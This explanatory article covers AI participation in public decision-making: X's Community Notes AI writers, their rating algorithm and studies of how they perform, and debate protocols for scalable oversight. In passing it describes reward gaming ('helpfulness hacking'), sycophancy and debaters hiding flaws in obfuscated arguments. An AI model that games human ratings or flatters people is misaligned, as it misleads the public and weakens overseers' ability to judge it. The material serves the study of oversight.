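# AI systems as participants in debate, adjudication and deliberation under human oversight

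## What does it mean for an AI system to take part?

An AI participant is an AI system that contributes its own arguments, draft rulings, proposals or other text to a process in which people decide. On the social network X, AI systems write short corrections to misleading posts, and volunteers rate those corrections. Researchers set AI systems to argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Other AI systems draft arbitration awards or propose wording that a divided group might accept. These systems are built on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

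In each case the AI system contributes and people decide. The value of this division of roles depends on who judges, how well they understand what they are judging, and whether they can really reject it.

### Four roles on one street

Take an invented city that must decide whether to close Mill Street, a shopping street with a clinic at one end, to cars.

An AI system can write a public text. For example, a post circulating in the neighbourhood claims that ambulances will no longer reach the clinic, but the council's plan keeps a lane open for them. An AI system writes a two-sentence correction with a link to the plan, and residents rate it. If enough of them find it helpful, including people who disagree about the street closure, the correction appears under the post. The residents judge the text and make the final decision on it, but that decision only affects what readers of the post see,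 not what happens to the street. Community Notes on X works roughly this way.

An AI system can instead argue a side. The councillors want to know whether shops lose trade when a street closes to cars, and the evidence is several hundred pages of sales figures from other towns. One AI system argues that shops do lose trade, another argues that they don't, and each disputes the other's reading of the figures. Researchers call this a debate protocol. A panel of councillors listens and picks the better-supported answer. The full council still votes on the closure, and it may close the street even if it expects the shops to lose trade.

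Suppose a florist applies for a permit under a delivery permit scheme, the permit office refuses, and she appeals. An AI system drafts a ruling, with reasons, from her file and the permit rules. This is adjudication, which means deciding a dispute between parties by applying rules to evidence. An appeals officer checks the draft against the file, then signs it, rewrites it or rejects it. The same person judges the draft and decides the case, perhaps within the same ten minutes, so much depends on how carefully the officer reads.

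The parking spaces are still in dispute, so the council invites sixty residents to deliberate over two weekends, exchanging reasons before they reach a shared position or vote. An AI system summarises what people have said, translates for those who speak little of the local language, and proposes a statement that most residents might sign. The residents amend or reject the wording and vote on the result. The council makes the final decision unless it has promised to follow theirs.

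### Contributing, deciding and helping in private

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) separate contributing from deciding by letting both people and language models write notes but only people rate them. They argue that trust in the system depends on who evaluates a note, not on who drafts it. A badly wrong draft can then do little harm, provided the raters notice the error. Columbia Journalism Review found one AI-written note that placed a September 2025 incident after the end of Donald Trump's presidency, and another that called the sitting president a private citizen. Human raters voted against showing either note.

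The line between assisting and taking part is harder to draw in deliberation. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) lists five jobs for AI in citizens' discussions: moderation, translation, summarising, help with writing, and facilitation. These are not equally modest kinds of assistance. As the paper defines it, a moderating system decides whether a citizen's contribution is acceptable, and if nobody reviews that decision, the system has made it alone.

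Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, distinguish AI that finds agreement in what people have already said from AI that writes a consensus statement itself, which they think risks replacing deliberation. On Mill Street, an AI system might summarise the residents' requests by pointing out that fifty of the sixty have each asked for a loading bay, or it might propose a compromise that nobody in the room had thought of. Both count as contributions as long as the residents can reject them, but the compromise shapes the outcome far more.

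An AI system takes part only when its output is submitted to the shared process for others to judge. A councillor who asks a chatbot to tidy her speech before a vote is using a private tool, because she decides what to keep, delivers the speech as her own and answers for it. Li and colleagues draw the same distinction between AI systems that submit notes themselves and AI "co-pilots" that help a human writer find sources and polish a draft. Private use can still be harmful. If most of the sixty residents consult the same chatbot beforehand, it may influence the meeting more than any official AI participant would, even though nobody will have rated its output.

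A person can also formally hold the final decision without actually making it. Oversight means that people can check what an AI system produced and can stop or change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a "human in the loop" as someone who reviews and approves a system's actions before it carries them out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets more conditions. The overseer must know that they may override the system, must have trained on cases where it is wrong, must face no career penalty for overriding it, and must be able to see its confidence and limits when deciding.

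People can rely on automated recommendations too much or too little. The same work cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when they had automation. It also cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. The appeals officer on Mill Street could do either. If she signs every draft, she has handed the decision to the system, whatever her job title.

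### What a language model is, and what human feedback does to it

A large language model predicts which words are likely to follow the words it has received. It learns to do this from text across the internet rather than from hand-written rules. Whenever it predicts badly, the training procedure slightly changes the strengths of the connections inside it. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but a likely continuation may be false. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that such a model also tends to reproduce patterns in its training data, including harmful and biased ones. Developers then train the model further and add other parts, such as web access, filters and a chat window. The AI system is the whole product. ChatGPT,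 for example, is a system, and GPT-5 is a model it uses.

Human feedback is one ingredient of that further training. People judge what the model wrote by rating it, ranking it or choosing between two versions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those judgments to change the model. Suppose the city wants a model that writes good leaflets about the closure. It shows residents two leaflets at a time and asks which is better. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers ask for comparisons because people give inconsistent scores. When several residents have judged the same pair, the city combines their answers, for instance by majority.

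Residents can't read every leaflet the model might write, so the city trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which leaflets they would prefer. The language model then writes many leaflets, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of leaflet more likely. The language model learns from residents' choices rather than from a definition of a good leaflet, so if they picked leaflets for their confident tone, it learns to write in that tone.

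A human jury is a group of people who independently rate or decide on what an AI participant produced. It need not sit in a court. The residents in this story are a human jury, and so are the residents who rate the ambulance correction.

Coyne asks what such people are there to do, and finds three answers in the research on RLHF. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them freely. They may supply evidence about some fact. Or they may hold authority as a "mini-legislature" that represents the wider public, in which case their verdict binds because of who they are. Coyne thinks the same people can both supply evidence and hold authority, and borrows the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries track the truth and because their members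 are chosen at random.

On Mill Street, questions of fact are fairly easy to tell from questions of value. Whether the plan keeps a lane for ambulances is a matter of fact, and a jury of any size can get it wrong. Whether quiet matters more than parking is for the residents to decide, and no expert can correct them on it in the same way. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, cautioned in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the early debate experiments used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, which many real questions lack. Good results on questions like the ambulance lane are therefore little evidence about questions like quiet versus parking.

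### When the system knows more than its judges

Even on plain matters of fact, the reliability of a verdict depends on the judge's ability to check it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of people who must judge computer code but cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. The agenda lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the things that can distort such judgements. It adds that people without expertise can judge an expert's trustworthiness by surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. This may work tolerably well with human experts, but the agenda treats it as an open question whether similar signals exist for AI models.

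The AI system arguing for the closure might rely on a traffic simulation with forty assumptions. A councillor can judge whether the argument is coherent and whether the system answered her question, but she probably can't tell whether one of the assumptions is absurd. If developers then train the system on her verdicts, they reward it for arguments in which she doesn't notice an absurd assumption. Julian Michael, a computer scientist then at New York University, described the difficulty to Quanta Magazine by asking, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?"

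Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, and debate between AI systems is one proposed solution. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

### Why let AI systems take part

The most straightforward case for AI participation is that it adds speed and coverage. Li and colleagues describe professional fact-checking as often slow and limited in scale, and expect language models to reach the many obscure claims that volunteers don't get to. Experience on X fits that expectation. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported 86.0% growth in the notes that X shows broadly, and that most of the AI-written notes shown broadly were on posts for which no person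 had proposed a note. In deliberation, Enríquez and colleagues put the typical citizens' assembly at 50 to 200 people, and even well-funded deliberative polls at a few hundred, because organisers must pay for facilitators, venues and participants' time. Software that summarises and translates costs little more for each extra person.

Some researchers also hope that people will judge better with AI participants than without them. Zachary Kenton, who co-led a Google DeepMind study of debate, reasoned in Quanta Magazine that a judge who hears both sides should be better informed. Li and colleagues would like volunteer raters to hear both sides too, with one AI system attacking a note's sources and logic and another defending them. A councillor who won't read several hundred pages of sales figures might still follow a debate about the six pages that matter.

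AI developers have a further reason, which is that they can use the judgments to train models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human training labels as expensive and machine-made labels as brittle or open to exploitation. Residents who rate a correction because they care about their street also produce labels. Li and colleagues want to train note-writing models on such ratings, an approach they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. It appeals to them because the ratings come from a large and divided public instead of a small group of paid labellers.

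### Why hesitate

The most serious worry also comes from that training signal. Ratings measure whether people found a text helpful or convincing, so a system that learns from them may learn to persuade even when it is wrong. Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking" and expect the risk to grow as models get better at assembling respectable-looking evidence for nearly any claim. A related tendency is sycophancy, in which a model flatters or validates its users even when doing so makes its answers less accurate. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which messages from language models shifted people's views on policy as effectively as messages written by people.

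Accountability can also be lost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a ration shop in India that relied on Aadhaar, the national identity system. The shop denied someone food, and no identifiable person was effectively responsible. The work argues that naming a manager does not fix this if the manager neither understands the system nor can change it. The florist could end up in a similar position if the officer points to the draft, the supplier points to the officer's signature, and nobody can explain the refusal. Human juries can make this worse. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises that independent people shaped its system while it keeps most of the control, so that blame for harm appears to pass to those people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) acknowledges that even the question of who should train and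 run AI that mediates between citizens is unsettled.

People may also stop taking part. Li and colleagues ask whether volunteers will go on writing notes, and perhaps rating them, once AI systems produce well-researched ones in bulk. Enríquez and colleagues think more than participation would be lost, because the benefits of deliberation come from the effort people put in, and an agreement that an AI system produced without that effort would lack the civic learning that makes agreement valuable.

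Other online communities offer some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. People interviewed for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) said they could no longer tell whether an answer came from a person or an AI system. The study also finds that a platform's deals with AI companies can reduce volunteers' motivation. According to *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), Wikipedia has barred nearly all contributions written with the help of language models because so many were unacceptable. The paper calls the effect of such material on contributors' enthusiasm dire. *Good Question!* (2026) cites research showing that activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Programming communities on Reddit, where social ties are stronger, showed no comparable drop.

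However, Stack Overflow's decline followed the arrival of a private tool that people could consult without visiting the site. It doesn't show what happens when an AI system contributes openly and people still make the decisions. On X, where AI contributes in this way, human-written notes have continued to reach the public, often on fast-moving topics or ones that call for nuance.

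## Can AI systems write for the public while people decide what is shown?

X's Community Notes is the largest example in use of AI systems writing for the public with people judging what they write. When the program started in January 2021, volunteers wrote and rated all the notes. X admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. AI writers cannot rate other writers' notes, as Analytics India Magazine reported when the pilot began, so an AI note needs approval from the same volunteers as a human one.

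SpaceXAI, whose staff run Community Notes, also runs the busiest AI writer, which is called the Community Writer. Researchers and independent developers run others.

### From a flagged post to a public note

Suppose the false claim about ambulances on Mill Street appears on X. A reader who doubts it can press a button to request a note, or ask X's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. X uses these signals to sort posts into four feeds that AI writers can read. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, the SpaceXAI team's own account of the system, gives the size of each feed in June 2026. The largest took in about 24,400 posts a day and required only one indirect signal, such as a question to Grok. The smallest took in about 430 a day and required explicit note requests from several people. Because signals take time to accumulate, the median post was about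 three hours old in the largest feed and ten hours old in the smallest. AI writers must earn the right to submit notes, and access to the larger feeds, through their record.

The Community Writer first predicts whether a post is likely to get a Helpful note, and drops about five in six posts from the largest feed on that basis. If the ambulance post passes this step, two language models search the web and X, and each drafts up to three notes unless it judges that the post needs no correction or the sources are inadequate. A scoring model picks the best draft from each. Other models then check for bad drafts to reject, such as one that repeats a mistake raters have recently penalized or cites a page whose picture doesn't match the post's. In June the system drafted notes for about 77,000 posts from the largest feed and submitted notes on about 9,000 of them.

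Raters see purple text identifying the ambulance note as AI-generated. They may find the note through a notification or in a tab that, according to Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking*, offers each contributor ten posts whose notes need ratings. They mark the note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons. A note generally needs at least ten ratings before it can reach Helpful status. Meanwhile, the Community Writer checks the ratings every minute and may delete its own note after as few as three if the note looks unlikely to succeed.

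Once the note's score is high enough, X still holds it back for at least 30 minutes. The delay can last up to three hours if a statistical model predicts that the note would soon lose its status, according to a March 2025 version of X's documentation. Then everyone who sees the post sees the note. The delay matters because a note can't slow a post's spread until people can see the note. Slaughter and colleagues, whose work the SpaceXAI team cites, found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

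### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

In a simple majority vote, the side with more raters would win. The bridging algorithm instead estimates how much of a note's support remains after accounting for raters' usual allegiances.

It counts a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. It then searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings in this equation:

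predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater intercept, i_u, is high for people who rate most notes generously. The note intercept, i_n, is high for notes that people like more than the rest of the equation predicts. The rater factor f_u and the note factor f_n place raters and notes on the same scale. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if their signs differ. The algorithm infers the scale only from who has agreed with whom. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that in practice the scale closely follows politics, with left-leaning rating patterns below zero and right-leaning ones above.

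The note intercept is the note's helpfulness score. The usual threshold for Helpful status is 0.40, and a note keeps that status until its score drops below 0.39. X revises its rules often (the change log has entries for both 17 and 18 March 2025), so these numbers could change.

Suppose two notes appear under the ambulance post, and the same ten people rate both. The plain note says that the plan keeps a lane open for ambulances, and links to the plan. The taunting note says the same and adds that opponents of the closure are lying again. Eight raters have a rater factor of +1 and tend to side with the closure's supporters, and the other two have a factor of −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ be 0.2 and assume every rater is equally generous, so i_u is 0 for each.

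| | Eight raters at +1 | Two raters at −1 | Average rating | Note factor | Note intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taunting note | all 1 | both 0 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Plain note | four 1, four 0.5 | one 1, one 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.55 |

For the taunting note, the equation has to give 1 for the eight and 0 for the two, so 0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0. This gives a note factor of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.30. The factor accounts for much of the note's support, as enthusiasm expected from people on that side. The plain note averages 0.75 in both groups, so its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55. The taunting note has the higher average rating, but only the plain note has an intercept above 0.40.

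The real calculation estimates every rater and every note together. It also penalises notes with few ratings, which this example leaves out.

### Why well-liked AI notes reached the public less often

Li and Bakker, both at MIT, built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok-4-fast gathered evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post deserved a note and, if so, wrote one. It declined to write notes for about 36% of the posts it received, mostly because readers were unlikely to find them misleading.

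The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and volunteers wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. The researchers compared the two groups of notes using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. The groups are only partly matched, because about half of the AI notes had no human note on the same post.

Raters of every political leaning marked AI notes helpful more often than human notes. Among left-leaning raters, the average AI note got 80% helpful ratings and the average human note 68%. The figures were 90% and 77% among neutral raters, and 73% and 67% among right-leaning raters. After Li and Bakker adjusted for differences in note quality and rater generosity, the AI advantage was still about ten percentage points among neutral raters, but only about one point among right-leaning raters.

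The advantage is also smaller in direct comparisons. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were tied 71% of the time, the AI note was rated higher 15.8% of the time, and the human note 13.2%. If every post counts equally, the AI note had the higher helpfulness score in 46.4% of comparisons, with a margin of error that just reaches 50%. So the AI notes were about as good as the human notes on the same posts, and the larger gap in the pooled ratings may be partly due to posts on which no volunteer wrote a note.

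Yet only 13.07% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. This seems to be mainly because the AI notes arrived late. A volunteer can write as soon as she notices a misleading post, but an AI writer has to wait until enough users have flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Earlier notes are visible for longer and placed more prominently, so they collect more ratings. The median human note had 51 ratings, and the median AI note had 22.

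Having few ratings lowers a note's score because the algorithm pulls every score towards zero with a fixed force, while each rating pulls it back towards what raters thought. Suppose, for illustration, that this force equals the pull of five indifferent ratings. Two equally liked notes that would both score 0.48 with unlimited ratings would then score 0.39 with 22 ratings and 0.44 with 51. Only the note with 51 ratings would clear the threshold.

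Li and Bakker tested this explanation in several ways. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the gap disappeared, with 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes reaching Helpful status. When they compared only notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, the rates were 21.6% for AI notes and 22.8% for human notes, too close to tell apart. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

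In the 30-rating test, a high rating count could be a result of Helpful status as well as a cause, because X shows Helpful notes to many more people, some of whom may rate them. The one-hour comparison largely avoids this problem but covers only 405 notes. Timing probably explains most of the gap, though these tests can't show that it explains all of it.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found what looks like the opposite, with AI notes reaching Helpful status about twice as often as human ones. This analysis for the R Street Institute, an American policy organisation, used X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026. It covers 31,464 notes from 24 AI writers and 392,451 notes counted as human.

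| Source | Who ran it | Period | Measure | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | MIT researchers, testing their own writer | Nov 2025 – Jan 2026 | Notes reaching Helpful status, on posts their writer chose | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Purnell | R Street Institute | Sept 2025 – Mar 2026 | All notes reaching Helpful status | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Purnell | R Street Institute | Sept 2025 – Mar 2026 | Helpful notes as a share of those with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
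| *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design* | SpaceXAI, which runs the program and the Community Writer | 2–29 June 2026 | Share of all Helpful notes | 52% (Community Writer alone) | 48% (all other writers, human and AI) |

Although the periods overlap, the human success rate is 18.02% in the MIT study and 8.9% in Purnell's, most likely because the studies cover different posts. Li and Bakker looked only at posts that users had flagged and that their system selected as worth correcting. Human notes also do well on such posts. Purnell's human notes cover everything volunteers chose to write about, including obscure posts that few raters see. AI writers look much better in his comparison partly because they work on more promising posts.

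The human writers are also a more mixed group, with both veterans and beginners. An AI writer has to pass quality checks before raters see any of its notes, and it can submit fewer notes if its earlier ones do badly. The MIT writer's success rate of 13.07% was still higher than that of about 85% of individual human writers.

Some of the notes in the human group may have been written by software, because Purnell counts a note as AI-written only if it came through X's official channel for AI writers. Columbia Journalism Review describes an apparently automated account outside that channel that wrote over fifty thousand notes in a year, warning users about deceptive sites.

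Purnell prefers to measure the share of Helpful notes among those that received a final verdict, which is 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. Only about a fifth of AI notes and an eighth of human notes received a verdict. Leaving out notes that nobody rated is sensible, since they haven't failed. But the measure also leaves out notes that X holds back because too much of their support comes from one political side. A writer who specialised in taunting notes could therefore do well on this measure, because many of its failures wouldn't be counted.

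Purnell also estimates that if volunteers rated 7,040 neglected AI notes, about 6,190 would be rated Helpful. The estimate assumes the neglected notes are as good as the ones that received verdicts. Some probably are, but others may have few ratings because hardly anyone saw the post or because raters found nothing worth saying.

The estimate that AI writers contributed between $577,000 and $3.4 million in fact-checking labour needs a similar discount. The middle figure, $1.73 million, is one hour of an editor's pay ($55.11) for each of the 31,464 AI notes. X showed only 5,673 of those notes to the public, which would be worth about $313,000 at the same rate.

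According to SpaceXAI's paper, by June 2026 the Community Writer alone was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones, while using only 22% of all ratings. Of the ratings that people gave to its notes, 29% went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for notes by "top writers", the small group of volunteers with the best records. The Community Writer uses ratings more efficiently partly because the system deletes its poorly rated notes early. If the ambulance note is deleted after three bad ratings, no fourth person has to rate it. Early deletion spares volunteers work, but it also makes the 22% figure weak evidence about whether the notes themselves are better.

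None of these sources is entirely independent. SpaceXAI is assessing its own product, Li and Bakker wrote an earlier paper with members of the Community Notes team, and R Street uses its findings to argue against European-style rules on content moderation. But the underlying notes and ratings are public, so a sceptic can rerun much of the analysis.

### Does "helpful" mean true?

All these percentages measure approval, which is a better sign of accuracy when it comes from people who usually disagree with each other. But the bridging algorithm doesn't protect against mistaken beliefs that both camps share, or against errors that few raters can check.

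There is little direct evidence on accuracy, and most of it predates the AI writers. SpaceXAI's paper cites a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, who judged 97% of the Community Notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Those notes covered a subject with plenty of good sources, and they appeared before X allowed AI writers.

There is only indirect evidence of how accurate AI notes are. Li and Bakker found that their system cited somewhat more reliable outlets than volunteers did, averaging 3.5 against 3.2 on a 0-to-5 scale for factual reporting. But the scale covered only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes, and a reliable newspaper may still not support the sentence that cites it. In Purnell's data, raters ticked "incorrect" in 31.9% of unhelpful ratings on AI notes and 31.6% of those on human notes. Raters apparently suspect errors about equally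 often in both, but they can also tick "incorrect" when they dislike a note, and they can only report errors they notice.

People and AI systems both miss some mistakes at first. Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI writer called Zesty Walnut Grackle that produced mistaken notes about the "No Kings" protests. It later posted a correction, with a screenshot of its earlier note, stating that the video in question was in fact from 2025.

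The design of the Community Writer gives some grounds for concern. SpaceXAI trained one of its two writing models on what people had previously found helpful, and the instructions for the other ask for notes that are convincing as well as objective and well sourced. The models that filter the drafts largely predict how raters will respond, although one compares a note's sources with the pictures in the post. This design favors accuracy as long as raters catch mistakes, but a persuasive error can do just as well as an accurate note when raters miss it.

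An accurate note can also fail, sometimes deservedly. Raters who marked AI notes unhelpful most often said the note wasn't needed. They gave this reason in 50.6% of such ratings, compared with 42.4% for human notes. One AI note correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Purnell estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

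Purnell also reports that 25.9% of AI notes about satire and jokes reached Helpful status, compared with 6.6% of human ones. The study sorted notes by the words they contain, so this category mostly contains notes whose writer had already recognised a joke and said so. The difference therefore doesn't show that AI systems are good at spotting jokes.

In other cases a true note fails because one side rejects it. Political notes are the least likely to be shown. Purnell found that 15.8% of AI notes on politics reached Helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human ones. The AI figure is encouraging and fits raters' comments that AI notes are less argumentative. But about five in six AI notes on politics were still not shown to the public, and some of those were presumably accurate.

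People can also organise to vote a note down. Columbia Journalism Review followed a note disputing a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine, which reached Helpful status about three hours after a contributor proposed it. The account behind the claim, Shadow of Ezra, then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and after about a day X stopped showing it. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty other such appeals by that channel and another. Notes written by AI would be just as exposed to these appeals.

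### Are AI notes crowding out human writers?

In June 2026, 42% of posts with a Helpful note had notes only from AI writers, and 30% had notes only from people. The remaining 28% had proposals from both. SpaceXAI's team concludes that AI writing adds to human writing instead of replacing it. In its view, people who saw the posts with only AI notes found the AI note helpful and felt no need to write their own.

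That may be right, but if volunteers stay away from a post because an AI system has already proposed a note, the AI's note replaces one they might have written. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. The 42% therefore includes both posts that people would have missed and posts that they would have corrected later.

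Purnell offers better evidence that nothing had gone wrong by early 2026. People wrote about 60,000 notes in September 2025 and 69,000 in February 2026. The March figure of 54,000 covers only about the first three weeks. But AI writers produced just 12.7% of notes in March. Purnell expected their share to reach 10 to 20% by mid-year, yet by May eight AI bots were writing half of all notes, according to a count in the publication Indicator that Li and Bakker cite.

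According to SpaceXAI's figures, the Community Writer made about 40,000 submissions in the four weeks of June. If that was 41% of all proposals, everyone else together proposed a little under 60,000. Previously, people alone had written slightly more than that in a typical month. Some of the other June proposals came from other AI writers, so human writing may well have fallen, though it probably didn't collapse.

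The number of Helpful notes, which grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, supports the same conclusion. If the Community Writer still produced 52% of them, all other writers together produced 0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89 times as many as the program had before AI writers arrived. Human writers would then have at least a tenth fewer notes shown than before. This is only an estimate, because it combines a share from June with growth up to September, and the June share excludes Collaborative Notes, a pilot feature. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI notes only add to human ones.

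A modest decline might be worth accepting for nearly twice as many Helpful notes. The decline would be more worrying if the people who stopped were those who cover what AI systems miss, including the fast-moving topics on which human notes often do well. The Community Writer's first filter also discards some posts that deserve a note. The largest feed contains 73.4% of the posts on which people write Helpful notes, but only 55.8% remain after the filter, so volunteers have to find the rest.

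Li and Bakker rightly say that nobody can randomly assign posts to human writers on a live platform, because volunteers choose their own posts. SpaceXAI could, however, keep the Community Writer away from a random sample of flagged posts and count how many people then correct. If people corrected most of these posts, the 42% would largely reflect work taken over from volunteers, and if the posts stayed uncorrected, it would reflect extra coverage. SpaceXAI already does something similar by letting the Community Writer submit a second note on a random 10% of posts.

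## Does hearing AI systems argue help a person judge correctly?

In a debate, a second AI system looks for weaknesses in the first system's argument and tells the judge what it finds, whereas a volunteer who rates a Community Note has to look for weaknesses largely on her own. In two recent experiments, people judged factual claims somewhat more accurately after an AI debate than before it, while hearing a single AI advocate did not improve their accuracy. Neither experiment compared debate with an AI system that simply gives its own best answer.

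### How a debate could expose a lie

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the basic protocol in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so training pushes each towards statements that win. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer, because a system that has trained against a capable opponent should have learned to open with an answer it can defend.

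In the paper's example, two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening early could have been confident and wrong, so the debate should end only when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. Alice and Bob pursue one line of objections rather than listing everything that matters about holidays, which keeps the debate short enough for a person to follow.

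The proposal relies on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honest debaters win more often and training favours honesty. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether it holds for a given kind of judge and question.

The mathematical argument for debate assumes perfect debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes but can only do small checks. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. The judge has time to test only one number, so Alice must say how many primes lie below 500 and how many lie above. If she says 95 and 75, Bob points to the 75, which should be 73. Alice splits that range in two, and Bob again points to the half with the false count. After about ten steps they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether it is prime, and so catches the error in the original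 count with only some addition and one test.

The general result uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Write H(q, x, y) for the judge's verdict on question q after Alice says x and Bob replies y. Alice should win a two-statement debate exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

that is, when she can say something that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one proposed answer can settle problems in NP, which computer scientists generally believe is a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy and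 don't expect real AI systems to solve all of PSPACE.

The paper also reports one small experiment without any language. Two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a third, which had to identify the digit. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't fake one. Debate depends on the judge having some evidence that the debaters can't fake. As the paper points out, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

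### Arguments that nobody can untangle

Bob catches the false count of primes because he can always tell which half is wrong. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which arises when a debater can't tell which part of an opponent's argument is wrong. On Mill Street, an AI system might argue that traffic will flow smoothly after the closure because all forty assumptions in its simulation are sound. Its opponent can see from other towns that the conclusion is wrong, but can't tell which assumption is false. Whichever one it attacks will probably turn out to be fine, so the false conclusion stands. The problem arose in experiments before theorists had an answer to it.

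One response is to make the whole argument checkable. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dropped an unrealistic assumption of the 2018 theory, that the honest debater can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In their protocols, an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that people could judge. For the traffic simulation, they would have to defend every assumption in detail in a document.

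*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the two sides different jobs. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator says how probable each one is, without having to find the false one. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the prover can't reliably find a wrong probability, it loses. In the traffic example, the estimator could give many of the assumptions a low probability. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is either would have no probability it could safely challenge.

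The paper proves that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can win too, but only if it finds a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The traffic argument is unstable. If the forty assumptions are independent and each is 99% likely, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^40, or about 67%. At 98% each, it is about 45%. Lowering each probability by one percentage point therefore changes the conclusion from probably true to probably false, and nobody can estimate traffic assumptions that precisely.

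The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. That is sensible if a false approval does more harm than a missed one, but it could rule out much legitimate technical reasoning. A July 2026 revision fixed an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability. The proofs still assume that people answer the small questions correctly once the debate reaches them.

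### What the early experiments compared

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which one AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer and nobody argues against it. They normally assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%.

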